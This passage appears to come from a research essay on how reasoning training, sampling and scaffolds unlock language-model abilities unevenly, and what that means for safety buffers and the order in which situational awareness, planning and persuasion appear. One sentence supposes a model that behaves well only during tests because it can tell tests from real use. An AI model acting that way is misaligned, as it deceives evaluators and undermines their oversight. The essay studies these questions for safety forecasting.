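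Davidson and colleagues recommend a "safety buffer", in which developers start protective measures before a model reaches a dangerous level, because later techniques may raise its abilities. If gains are unequal, the buffer must cover the largest gain that a future technique might give the dangerous capability. The average gain on ordinary benchmarks could greatly underestimate this.

### An uneven gain from longer thinking

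In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) show how unequal the benefit of inference-time compute can be in current models. They wrote 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants, and the strictest score is the chance that a model is right on all sixteen attempts at a family, four per variant.

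Raising the reasoning effort of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon from low to high lifted its score from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematical and symbolic tasks, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on visual ones. The visual score still had about 30 points left to gain, so a ceiling on the test does not explain the small rise. Across the 18 models in the main comparison, 73% of wrong answers were errors of visual perception, most often a misjudged position or a miscount. Longer thinking probably helps little on visual tasks because it cannot recover details that the network missed when it processed the image.

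These results are in percentage points, so they can't be used directly in the formula. They also vary between models. Gemini 4 Neon did about as well at low effort as at its highest setting, while GPT-6.2 Astra scored at least 18 points lower at low effort. Still, they suggest that *g* for longer thinking can be large for one ability and close to zero for another in the same model.

Longer thinking mostly made the models more reliable. At both low and high effort, they almost always got at least one of the sixteen attempts right. Longer thinking would therefore do little to help them meet a threshold that requires one success, but it could help a lot with one that requires consistent success. Planning could benefit more than other abilities. If a plan has 20 steps that fail independently, and one failure ruins it, raising the success rate per step from 95% to 99% raises the chance of finishing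 from 36% to 82%. The same improvement would help much less with writing a single persuasive message.

### How long the gap lasts

If effective compute grows by *r* orders of magnitude a year, a gap of *D* orders of magnitude lasts *D*/*r* years. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses "effective compute" to mean training compute multiplied by the efficiency gain from better algorithms. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects estimates of that gain. In one, the compute needed for a given performance halves every eight months, and in the others, efficiency improves about threefold and fourfold a year.

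If algorithmic efficiency grows threefold a year and a developer's training compute grows slightly faster, effective compute grows tenfold a year, and *r* is 1. The table applies this rate, and one twice as fast, to the example above.

| Gain for A | Gain for B | Gap in orders of magnitude | Time at *r* = 1 | Time at *r* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1.5 | 18 months | 9 months |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 0.2 | 10 weeks | 5 weeks |
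| 1.8 | 0.2 | 3.1 | 37 months | 19 months |

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) finds much faster progress, with the compute needed to match a given level of capability falling by a factor of 16 to 60 a year between 2023 and 2025. That range includes post-training, so using it here would count the gains *g* twice, but it does suggest how quickly developers with fixed budgets could follow a leader. At those rates they would cover 1.5 orders of magnitude in 10 to 15 months, compared with about three years at threefold progress a year.

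Leading developers do not always use more compute for each new model. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 because OpenAI focused on scaling up post-training on a smaller model. In such a case, the model reaches capability thresholds because the training compute they require has fallen.

One developer may now be achieving roughly the faster rate in the table. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), based on eleven weeks of work with Anthropic's internal data and about fifteen staff interviews, concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. The main published measurement is an index of benchmark scores called AECI. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its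 Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the index has grown since October 2025 at 1.9 times its earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) adds that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 under other analysis choices and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other developers' models.

If the index rises linearly with the logarithm of effective compute, doubling the rate of growth cuts an 18-month gap to nine months, and growth 1.4 times as fast cuts it to about 13 months. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the change, so better software is the remaining explanation. In the example, compute and algorithms each contribute about half an order of magnitude a year. To double the total while compute grows at its old pace, algorithms must improve about three times as fast. Cotra estimates 2.5 to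 3 times. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI, though Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

A lasting increase in the rate of progress shortens every later gap, while a single jump moves every model up the scale but leaves later gaps lasting as long as before. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) grants that Anthropic's public models alone could fit a single jump at its Mythos model, with the same rate before and after, but he argues that the scores of unreleased models rule this out.

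The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist accepts the faster rate but questions its cause in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of comments begun in 2024. OpenAI's rate of progress on a similar public index roughly doubled in 2024, when reasoning models arrived, while Anthropic's did not double until late 2025. Each company sped up once, by a similar factor, and Anthropic's speed-up could have come later because it started large-scale reasoning training later. This is a serious alternative, because coding agents in 2024 were too weak to explain OpenAI's doubling. If reasoning training caused the acceleration, progress probably sped up most on tasks with checkable answers.

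Even on METR's account, the evidence concerns well-specified tasks, so it doesn't show that persuasion is improving twice as fast. If A is a checkable skill and B is not, faster progress could bring A forward by a year without changing when B arrives, which would lengthen the time between them. If progress toward both doubles in speed, developers may still train as many models between A and B as before, but they will have half as long to study each one. AI assistance could make up for some of the lost time if it speeds up safety research as much as other AI research.

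### When no amount of pretraining is equivalent

Davidson and colleagues give no compute-equivalent gain for many scaffolds. In 2023 an agent built on GPT-4 could look up a synthesis, write instructions for laboratory equipment and produce a chemical. A bare language model cannot do this however long its pretraining, because it isn't connected to any equipment. Pretraining also can't supply some parts of situational awareness, such as what a user's files contain or which company deployed the model last week, but a scaffold can put that information in the model's input. In these cases L_B has no value in the formula, so there was no gap for the technique to narrow or widen.

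Very large gains raise a milder version of the problem. As Epoch AI points out, there is not enough text for a pretraining run many orders of magnitude larger than today's, so no one could carry out the run that supposedly matches the technique. Synthetic text could make up the shortage, but it would probably change how performance grows with compute.

The S-shaped curve also makes the measure unstable near the top of a benchmark. If a score follows a logistic curve in the logarithm of compute, going from 98% to 99% takes about 18 times as many orders of magnitude of compute as going from 50% to 51%, so a few mislabelled questions can create the appearance of an enormous gain. A badly chosen baseline, such as a base model tested with the wrong prompt template, also inflates the measured gain. A technique can also make a model worse at something, in which case *g* is negative and the threshold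 moves further away.

The series of increasingly large base models that would test the fixed-order view also avoids most of these problems, because it gives L_A − g_A and L_B − g_B directly, without estimating either gain. The series still needs at least one model that crosses the threshold for A but not the one for B. If the two thresholds are 0.2 orders of magnitude apart and each base model uses ten times the compute of the last, probably no model will fall between them.

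## Whether reasoning training releases abilities or creates them

If reasoning training only releases abilities the model gained in pretraining, a developer could predict those abilities by testing the base model thoroughly enough. If it creates new abilities, they depend on the training tasks, and tests of the base model are much less useful for predicting them.

### Many attempts at one problem

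Researchers usually study the question with pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts at a problem is correct. If a model succeeds on a share *s* of independent attempts,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − *s*)ᵏ.

If a base model succeeds on 2% of tries, the chance that 256 tries all fail is 0.98²⁵⁶, or about 0.6%, so its pass@256 (the chance of at least one success in 256 tries) is about 99.4%. If reasoning training then raises the success rate to 80%, the single-attempt score rises fortyfold, but pass@256 only rises from 99.4% to practically 100%. Training made the model find a correct solution more often, which can look like a new ability in the single-attempt score even though the model could already find one.

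To estimate pass@k, researchers collect *n* attempts, count the *c* correct ones, and calculate what share of all possible sets of *k* attempts contains at least one success. A pass@k of zero doesn't prove that an ability is absent, only that it was out of reach for that number of attempts. A model that succeeds once in 100,000 tries has a 0.3% chance of succeeding at least once in 256, and a language model gives almost any sequence of tokens some tiny probability.

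### The base model catches up

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared reasoning-trained models with their base models on six mathematics benchmarks. The base models were Qwen2.5 with 7, 14 and 32 billion weights and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion. Another team had produced the trained versions using GRPO on school and competition problems. The trained models were clearly better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them on every benchmark when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, the 32-billion-weight base model led by about nine points at 128 attempts. The starting models also overtook the trained ones in programming and visual mathematics, although those starting models had already been through instruction tuning.

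Yue and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves on 2,000 competition problems and tested it as training went on. The table gives the percentage of problems it solved.

| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | Held-out problems, pass@1 | Held-out problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
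| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

Reasoning training made the model more reliable and slightly narrower. A trained model solved 19 of the 30 problems in the 2024 AIME competition, all of them among the 23 that its base model solved. Yue and colleagues also checked two of these problems and found that the base model assigned the trained model's answers about the same probability as its own most typical answers. They conclude that the base model limits what current reasoning training can achieve.

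Learning from a stronger model had a different effect. DeepSeek produced a 7-billion-weight model by distillation, fine-tuning a base model on long worked solutions written by its much larger R1. Its pass@k curve stayed well above the base model's throughout. *The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) reported a more controlled comparison, in which supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning used the same base model and the same dataset. With one attempt on Minerva, the reinforcement-learned model solved 41% of problems and the fine-tuned model 36%. With 256 attempts, the fine-tuned model solved 67%, the base model 63% and the reinforcement-learned model 55%. Both results fit what Venhoff and colleagues found about imitation.

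### Better sampling without training

If good solutions are already likely under the base model, better sampling might find them without any training. Karan and Du (2025) tested this in *Reasoning with Sampling* by sampling answers in proportion to *p*(*x*)⁴, where *p*(*x*) is the probability the base model gives to a whole answer *x*. This strongly favours answers that are already probable under the base model.

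Developers often do something similar by lowering the temperature, a setting that sharpens the probabilities of each token separately. Sharpening whole answers can give the opposite result. Suppose an answer can start with A, which leads to one answer with probability 0.4, or with B, which leads to three answers with probability 0.2 each, and that sharpening raises probabilities to the fourth power. Lowering the temperature weights A by 0.4⁴ and B by 0.6⁴, so B is picked 84% of the time. Sharpening whole answers weights A by 0.4⁴ and B by three times 0.2⁴, so A is picked 84% of the time. Sharpening whole answers therefore favors a first step that leads to one likely answer over one that leads to several less likely answers.

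Computing *p*(*x*)⁴ for every possible answer would take far too long, so Karan and Du approximate it. The model writes 192 tokens. The algorithm then picks a random position, has the model rewrite everything after it, and keeps or rejects the new version depending mainly on how probable the model finds the whole text. After ten such rewrites, the model writes the next 192 tokens. Nothing in the procedure checks whether an answer is right. These are the single-attempt scores for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, in percent:

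| Method | Competition mathematics | Programming | Hard science questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, ordinary sampling | 49.6 | 32.9 | 27.8 |
| Base model, low temperature | 69.0 | 51.2 | 35.3 |
| Base model, Karan and Du's sampling | 74.8 | 57.3 | 38.9 |
| After reinforcement learning on mathematics | 78.5 | 53.7 | 39.9 |

Lowering the temperature alone provided 19 of the 25 points that the full method gained in mathematics. Much of the apparent benefit of reinforcement learning here would therefore disappear if the base model were sampled at a lower temperature. The full method needs about nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling, but it also beat reinforcement learning on a test of general helpfulness with all three models that Karan and Du tested. No fixed rule can score helpfulness, so another language model judged the answers. This kind of release is therefore not limited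 to tasks whose answers can be checked automatically.

### Problems the starting model never solved

ProRL, a 2025 project involving NVIDIA researchers, is the best-known evidence that reinforcement learning can do more than release existing abilities. The team trained a model with 1.5 billion weights for much longer than usual, on tasks that included logic puzzles, and adjusted GRPO to keep the model exploring. They reported puzzle tasks on which the starting model failed on every attempt and the trained model always succeeded. DeepSeek had already distilled the starting model from R1, so it was not a base model.

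Wu and colleagues, several of whom had worked on ProRL, later tested its models with up to 16,384 attempts per problem. On nine of the puzzle tasks, the starting model matched ProRL when given enough attempts. In hard graph colouring, for example, it solved 12% of problems with one attempt and ProRL solved 96%, but with 2,048 attempts both solved them all. On three other tasks, including Boxnet, which asks for a plan to move boxes to their targets, ProRL kept its lead up to the largest number of attempts tried. Across all the benchmarks, a later version of ProRL solved 48 questions that the starting model did not, and failed on 175 that the starting model had solved. Some of these differences must be due to chance, since a model that rarely solves a question may solve it in one test and fail in the next. Still, ProRL's claim holds for a few tasks, and for others the original test probably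 used too few attempts.

In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, a 2026 ICLR paper, Yuan, Chen and colleagues ran a more controlled test, using invented string functions so that the model could not have learned the answers in pretraining. The model first learned to predict the output of each function separately. Reinforcement learning then rewarded it for correct answers to combinations such as *g*(*f*(*x*)). The model learned combinations it had not seen and solved problems that combined more functions than any in its training. The skill also transferred to a different task, as long as the model already knew that task's basic operations. Next-token training on the same data produced none of these results. According to a summary posted with the paper, the trained model's lead in pass@k shrinks on easy problems but widens on hard ones.

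Even here, the model might have learned during pretraining how to combine operations in general. *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies* (ICML 2026) avoids this uncertainty by training a small model from scratch on chains of symbol-rewriting rules. The experimenters therefore knew everything the model had seen and could check each step it wrote. Reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct final answers led the model to solve new problems that the pretrained version rarely solved, even with far more attempts.

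### Whether the results conflict

Lucky guesses could explain the base models' strong results. An AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a model guessing at random would have about a 64% chance of being right at least once in 1,024 attempts. Wen, Liu and Zheng (2026) argue that base models' pass@k scores include such guesses, and that reinforcement learning makes correct reasoning more common and spurious guesses rarer. Yue and colleagues had checked for this by reading the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. On school mathematics, the base model had at least one valid solution to 24 of 25 such problems. On AIME, after removing questions that were easy to guess, they found that the base model had valid reasoning for five of six problems and the trained model for four of six. These samples are small. Programming provides stronger evidence, because a program that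 passes a full set of tests is very unlikely to be a guess, and the pass@k curves crossed there too.

Training length alone doesn't explain why the results conflict. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) proposes that early training narrows the range of problems a model can solve and prolonged training widens it. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) supports the claim about prolonged training. On several sets of programming problems, models earned almost no reward for a long period, then improved abruptly. But in the runs that Yue and Wu tracked, pass@256 mostly kept falling until the last step, which was step 450 for Yue and step 300 for Wu. ProRL, despite its long training, lost more solvable questions than it gained. The starting model also matters. In *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025), the project whose Qwen and Llama models Yue and colleagues tested, a trained 24-billion-weight Mistral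 model stayed 13 to 30 points ahead of its base model up to 128 attempts. That test doesn't show whether the base model would have overtaken it with more attempts.

The best explanation is that some experiments used problems further beyond the starting model's abilities than others did. Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, repeated Yuan and colleagues' type of experiment with three small models. One operation moved the first digit of a five-digit string to the end, and the other added 3 to the first digit. All three models learned both operations almost perfectly, yet in 64 attempts none solved any held-out problem that combined them. Reinforcement learning then left two of the models at zero, while the third, Gemma-3-1B, rose to 48% on a single attempt. According to its logs, Gemma had solved 6 of the 2,000 training problems at least once before this training. When the other two models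 were first shown 100 worked combinations, they began to succeed on about 5% to 6% of attempts, and reinforcement learning raised this to 31% and 45%. It also raised the share of problems they solved at least once in 64 attempts (pass@64), from 7% to 32% and from 18% to 48%, so it did more than make the models more reliable on problems they could already solve.

A model trained with GRPO learns nothing from a problem when all its answers are wrong. *Select and Improve* (2026) found a similar limit in a different kind of mathematics. Reinforcement learning helped a model progress from two-part problems to longer chains only if the model had already seen two-part examples. In *OMEGA* (2025), models that had mastered two mathematical skills separately usually still failed at problems that needed both.

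The findings are therefore mostly compatible. On ordinary mathematics, which is common in base models' training data, reasoning training mainly helps a model solve more reliably the problems it could already sometimes solve. On unfamiliar combinations of known skills, training can make a model succeed often where it almost never did before, provided that it succeeds occasionally or that somebody supplies examples. Yue and colleagues' claim that the base model limits what the training can achieve is too strong as a general rule, but it describes their own benchmarks well.

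### Elicitation and creation as questions of reach

Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, base the distinction on a model's *accessible support*, the set of behaviours it can produce in practice with limited attempts, search and training. Elicitation makes behaviours within this set more frequent, and creation enlarges the set. Knowing the type of training isn't enough to tell which has happened.

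Their argument starts from reinforcement learning with a penalty for moving away from the starting model. If *p*₀(*y*) is the starting probability of answer *y*, *R*(*y*) its reward and *β* the strength of the penalty, the ideal result of training is

*q*(*y*) = *p*₀(*y*) · exp(*R*(*y*)/*β*) / *Z*,

where *Z* makes the probabilities add up to 1. If correct answers earn 1 and wrong ones 0, training multiplies the odds of a correct answer by exp(1/*β*). A success rate of 2% becomes 75% when *β* is 0.2, and 99.8% when *β* is 0.1. An apparent leap in ability can thus come from a small change in how hard a developer trains. With *β* at 0.05, even a one-in-a-million answer would become almost certain. In practice, training learns only from answers that the model writes, so it would probably never find that one. The formula is also an idealization, and some developers leave the penalty out altogether,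 as Yue and colleagues did in their own runs.

Li and Liu describe some behaviours as lying behind "barriers", meaning that the model would have to pass through several unlikely intermediate steps to succeed. Search, rewards for intermediate steps, tools and interaction with an environment can help the model get past these barriers, which Li and Liu count as creation. Reinforcement learning in tool-using environments might therefore add more than reinforcement learning on mathematics does. Their paper reports no experiments and gives no single way to measure accessible support, so whether a gain counts as creation can depend on the number of attempts. A tester who makes 64 attempts will probably miss a behaviour that appears once in 10,000, but a large training run may produce it many times and reinforce it.

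Balasubramanian, Lin and colleagues (2026) provide unusually direct evidence of a dormant ability. They ran a small base model and its post-trained version on the same prompts and averaged the difference between their activations, the numbers that pass through the network as it processes text. They used a linear map to convert this average difference, called a direction, into the activation space of a larger base model. They then added it to the larger model's activations while it answered, without changing any weights. A direction from a Qwen3 model with 4 billion weights raised a 14-billion-weight base model's score on a mathematics test from 61.1% to 71.3%, compared with 67.8% for the larger model's own post-trained version.

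A single direction holds far too little information to teach mathematics, so the larger model must already have had most of the ability. Balasubramanian and colleagues also found that the method works better when pretraining has developed the ability more strongly. They propose that capabilities in general correspond to directions like this one, but they tested only step-by-step reasoning and mathematics, which are closely related. A useful next test would be to add the mathematics direction and measure its effect on planning and persuasion.

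In *NeuReasoner*, Javadov, Aitkazinov and colleagues (2026) tested where elicitation without training stops working, using tasks that went beyond mathematics and code. They used Qwen3 models, which can answer either directly or after long thinking. With thinking switched off, a scaffold had the model choose specialized prompts for itself, such as one for considering what other people believe and one for checking an answer, and then combine the results. In the larger models, the scaffold matched or beat the thinking mode on arithmetic, programming, weighing probabilities and learning from rewards. It fell short on tasks that required risky choices, such as pumping up a balloon for points that are lost if it bursts, or decisions in changing conditions, such as choosing among slot machines whose payoffs keep drifting.

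These failures are interesting because such games are closer to real-world planning than mathematics problems are. But they don't show that reasoning training created the missing skill. Both modes of Qwen3 run on the same post-trained weights, so the scaffold failed to bring out a skill the weights already contained. Because those weights had been post-trained, the scaffold's successes don't show what a true base model could do either. The mathematics and programming tests also used a version of the scaffold with tools.

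### Several abilities at once

A method can release several abilities quickly because it only has to change how often the model uses abilities it already has. Suppose a base model plans well on 2% of attempts, persuades on 1% and recognizes a test on 0.1%, and a new method multiplies the odds of success by 1,000 for each. The rates become 95%, 91% and 50%. All three abilities would have looked absent in ordinary use and would appear in one update. The equal multiplier is doubtful, though. Rewards act on the tasks in training, and Li and Liu's formula does not show that the effect extends to tasks that earned no reward. A method like Karan and Du's applies to any kind of text, so it is a more plausible route to a broad release, but they did not test it on any of these three abilities.

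Abilities that training creates should match the training tasks more closely than abilities it releases. *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) applied reinforcement learning to one model separately on five sets of tasks. Training on tool use raised the pass rate on an office automation test from 14.8% to 27.5%, partly because the model more often checked the inbox or message channels before acting. Training on charts taught it to measure marks with code instead of estimating them visually. If training creates dangerous abilities in this way, they will probably arrive unevenly, with planning well ahead of persuasion.

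Yuan and colleagues' transfer result is the main reason to doubt this neat division. Combining known skills is itself a skill, and a model that learned it in one field could apply it in others where it already had the component skills. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) also found that training on combined tasks improved the individual skills, but that training on individual skills may not be enough for combined tasks. One created ability could therefore release many others, much like the shared faculty that Soares describes. So far, the evidence for transfer between fields comes from artificial string tasks, and the failures in Qu's experiment and *OMEGA* suggest that the effect is fragile.

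Developers could look for abilities that are close to release by sampling a base model many times before training it. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) already describes using pass@k with many samples to judge base models on hard reasoning problems. Such tests also give a rough first guess at which abilities will emerge earliest. *What Will Post-Training Fix?* (2026) found that independent reinforcement-learning runs tend to improve performance on the same problems, but that measures of how close a model is to solving a problem account for only a minority of this predictable pattern. Persuasion would be especially hard to test this way, because experimenters would have to try all 256 messages on people to find the one that works.

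## Whether pretraining fixes the order of unlocking

Even if pretraining limits how far later training can raise each ability, it may not determine which ability comes out first. A fixed order requires a relation between abilities that no method of elicitation can change, such as one ability being a component of another.

### Abilities that need other abilities

If doing B requires doing A, no prompt, training run or scaffold can bring out B in a model that lacks A. In the notation for compute-equivalent gains, L_B − g_B can never be less than L_A − g_A. A new method can reduce the difference to zero, but it can't unlock B before A.

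This claim is easily confused with the weaker one that B usually takes more pretraining than A, because both predict the same order in an ordinary series of models. The weaker claim holds only for typical data and methods, since unequal gains can reverse the order.

The prerequisite argument does not establish an order among situational awareness, planning and persuasion. A model can write a convincing leaflet without knowing that it is a model, and it can solve a planning puzzle without persuasion or self-knowledge. Prerequisites do matter for abilities that combine these components. A model that deliberately behaves well only during tests has to tell tests from real use, and one that wins somebody over across weeks of conversation probably has to plan. Such combined abilities must come after their components.

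It also concerns the capabilities a model possesses, in Greenblatt and colleagues' sense, rather than those it exhibits. A model might use capability A as part of capability B and still fail when someone asks for A alone. A scaffold can also supply A from outside, as a calculator supplies arithmetic.

Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *What do Language Models Learn and When?*, tested whether models learn the components of a task before the whole task. They wrote 53 simple tasks, such as turning "run" into "running" or putting a word into capitals, and 38 composites that chain them, such as turning "run" into "RUNNING". They gave these to successive checkpoints, copies of a model saved partway through pretraining, and recorded when accuracy on each task first passed a fixed threshold. In 54 of 76 cases, models learned the composite no earlier than its components. In 19 they learned it before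 one component, and in three before both. All three involved taking the first letter of a word. Either the models could take a first letter inside a longer task before they could do it on request, or they solved the composite some other way. People can therefore be wrong about what an ability requires, even for tasks this simple.

The order in which models learned tasks was similar, with an average rank correlation of 0.81 over 45 pairs of models. The correlation was 0.87 between Amber and Crystal, which are the same size, even though Amber was trained mainly on ordinary language and Crystal on much more code. This supports a common order, but only for simple tasks and with prompting with examples as the only elicitation method. The similarity also dropped substantially when the team counted a task as learned once a model reached a set fraction of its own best score.

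A model that has the component skills may still fail to combine them, as in Qu's experiment and *OMEGA*. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) found in *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?* that showing models examples of the simple tasks could make them worse at the composite task. *Opening the Black Box*, a survey by Pan, Liang and colleagues (2026), describes LLaMA-2 models that reliably recalled the fact linking the two steps of a question but often failed to use it.

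### Readiness before display

A model can be ready to learn an ability long before its ordinary answers show any sign of it. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, measured this with checkpoints of OpenLLaMA models that had 3, 7 and 13 billion weights. On school mathematics and a broad knowledge test, weak checkpoints scored no better than chance when prompted with examples. After fine-tuning on the task, scores began to rise at much weaker checkpoints. The team described the pattern as

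score = *a* · max(*E* − *ℓ*, 0) + *b*,

where *ℓ* is the checkpoint's pretraining loss, its average error in predicting the next token, and *E* is the loss at which the score starts to rise. A larger *E* means that a weaker model is good enough. With *D* fine-tuning examples, *E* followed *k*(log *D*)^α + *C*, so more examples moved the starting point further towards weak models. By extending this curve back to the handful of examples that fit in a prompt, the team could sometimes predict when an ability would appear in models with up to four times the compute.

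Snell and colleagues fitted the curve separately for each task and did not study the order of tasks. But their formula suggests how an order could change. A developer with 20,000 examples of one ability and 20 of another may bring out the first in a model too weak for the second, even if the second would appear first under ordinary prompting.

The clearest evidence that a model can have an ability without showing it comes from small image generators. Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, trained models on large red, large blue and small red circles, then asked for small blue circles, which the models had never seen. With ordinary prompts, some runs succeeded after about 8,000 training steps and others never did. Two other methods, adjusting the model's internal numbers for "blue" or "small" and exaggerating the colour in the prompt, both worked in every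 run from about 6,000 steps, but not before.

This fits the fixed-order view in one respect, since no method could bring out the ability before training had produced it. But the delay between having the ability and showing it varied from run to run, so ordinary prompts could easily reveal two abilities in a different order from the one in which the model learned them. The training data also determined which concept the models learned first. They learned colour sooner when Park and colleagues increased the contrast between red and blue, and size sooner when the sizes differed more. These are toy models with a few concepts, though a similar delay appeared with photographs of celebrities.

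### One recipe on many checkpoints

The most direct evidence on order comes from applying the same post-training to a series of checkpoints. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) did this with the 7-billion-weight version of OLMo 2, an earlier model family from the Allen Institute. Two checkpoints each scored 3.5% on invented arithmetic problems, but after the same reinforcement learning, the best run from one reached 8.5% and the best run from the other 55%. A checkpoint from early in pretraining, at 34 billion tokens, gained 0.4 points on average. One from the end, at 3.9 trillion tokens, started at 2.5% and gained 79.5 points.

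Rewarding answers at random, which gives the model no information about which answers are right, did little until midtraining, the later stage with more specialized data. Five billion tokens into that stage, random rewards raised the average score by 27 points, because four of eight runs improved enormously. Although the effect appeared at some later checkpoints and not others, it is hard to explain unless the model already had most of the ability.

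The same reinforcement learning method released different abilities at different points in training. After 462 billion tokens of pretraining, it brought the model to 97.5% on looking up and linking invented facts, but only to 8.5% on arithmetic. Large gains in programming did not appear until midtraining. This is evidence against a single faculty that releases every ability at once, but it does not show that the order would be the same with a different method or different data.

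Pretraining loss can closely predict how well a model performs at a single skill after post-training. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* trained chess models with 5 million to 1 billion weights, first on human games and then on puzzles. Pretraining loss predicted puzzle scores better after reinforcement learning than before it, and the rank correlation strengthened from 0.93 to 0.99 as reinforcement learning increased. The models learned to consider more and better moves, but they looked no further ahead and still struggled with lines longer than five moves.

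More pretraining doesn't always make a model readier for reinforcement learning. In *Beyond Validation Loss* (2026), a study of robot control, an earlier checkpoint performed better after reinforcement learning than the final one. Before reinforcement learning, the earlier checkpoint had succeeded at least once on more tasks. Late in pretraining, the robot models fitted their limited training set more and more closely. Language models see far more varied data, so this may matter less for them.

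### Changing the data changes the order

The order of unlocking depends heavily on the choice of pretraining data, as well as the amount. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 1 billion weights on a mixture that was 20% mathematics. After only 4 billion tokens, reinforcement learning could raise its score on school mathematics from about 2% to 18%, although some runs at this stage failed. Mao and colleagues' model was seven times as large and had been trained on eight times as many tokens when it gained almost nothing on similar problems. The two teams used different tests and training settings, but the share of mathematics in the data probably explains much of the difference.

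The same team compared two ways of preparing a model for harder competition problems. Adding 10 billion math-rich tokens substantially increased the later gain from reinforcement learning. Making the model four times larger raised its starting score but hardly changed the gain. Reinforcement learning on mathematics also left scores on six general benchmarks roughly unchanged, so a large release of capability in one subject need not release capabilities in others.

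Very small amounts of pretraining data can determine whether reinforcement learning can later unlock an ability. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, trained small models from scratch on arithmetic problems set in different stories, such as animals in a zoo or teachers in a school. One setting appeared in pretraining only in very easy problems. When those problems made up 0.1% of the data or less, later reinforcement learning failed to transfer the models' skill to that setting. At 1%, it succeeded even on problems with 20 operations. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) similarly reports that, among commercial-scale models, one reinforcement-learning recipe worked well on Qwen but failed on Llama, and attributes the difference to Qwen's midtraining data, which was richer in reasoning.

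Data can also change when skills appear during pretraining. Cheng, Aletras and Valentino (2026), in *Logic Before Language*, trained a small model on formal logical derivations before giving it any English. It reached 80% on a selection of Liu and Sun's tasks with 36 billion fewer tokens of English than a model without this training, but made much the same progress on a grammar test. In *Different Corpora, Different Skills?* (2026), models trained on one corpus did better at grammar, while those trained on an encyclopedia mostly did better at tracking objects in a story. The stable order across Liu and Sun's models may therefore partly reflect how similar most large text collections are.

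### Small models that beat large ones

Targeted training can make a small model better than a much larger one at a single task. *Tiny Reward Models* (2025) trained models to judge which of two answers is better. A specialist with 400 million weights was competitive with a model 175 times its size at judging reasoning, and specialists with 150 million weights beat a 400-million-weight model trained on all the categories. In *Sub-Billion, Super-Frontier* (2026), the best small tuned model beat both frontier systems at identifying how a text relates two people or things, on all seven general datasets.

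These results refute the weaker claim as a general rule, since the small models gained one advanced ability without the many others that normally come with size. They do not refute the prerequisite argument, because sorting relations in a text does not require the frontier model's other skills. The gap between the larger and smaller tuned models was also widest on some datasets that needed more world knowledge. *Instruction Retrieval at Inference Time for Small Language Models* (2025) notes that the number of facts a model can store depends on its size, so fine-tuning cannot fully remove that limit.

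The comparison is also unequal because the small models were trained for the task, while the frontier models were only given a prompt. The general comparison leaves out one frontier model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, because it rarely produced answers in the required format. The large models may therefore be more capable than their results showed, which would explain some of the reversal. The section on persuasion discusses a more relevant case, a small model that researchers trained to persuade.

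### The experiment that would decide it

To test the order properly, researchers would apply every elicitation recipe to every pretraining checkpoint, test each resulting model on situational awareness, planning and persuasion, and note the earliest checkpoint at which each capability passes a fixed threshold. The table gives invented results for the three capabilities in that order, in billions of pretraining tokens.

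| Recipe | Fixed order | Released together | Released unevenly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting only | 1,000 / 2,000 / 3,000 | 1,000 / 2,000 / 3,000 | 1,000 / 2,000 / 3,000 |
| Reasoning training on mathematics | 500 / 1,000 / 1,500 | 500 / 500 / 500 | 1,000 / 500 / 3,000 |
| Training on persuasive dialogue | 700 / 1,400 / 2,100 | 600 / 600 / 600 | 1,000 / 2,000 / 600 |

If pretraining fixes the order, recipes change all the abilities' scores but never their ranking. If the abilities share a faculty, their scores under any one recipe are nearly equal, however far apart they were under prompting. If release is uneven, the ranking depends on what the recipe rewards. Existing studies suggest that a mixed result is most likely, in which true prerequisites come first under every recipe but the order of other abilities can vary.

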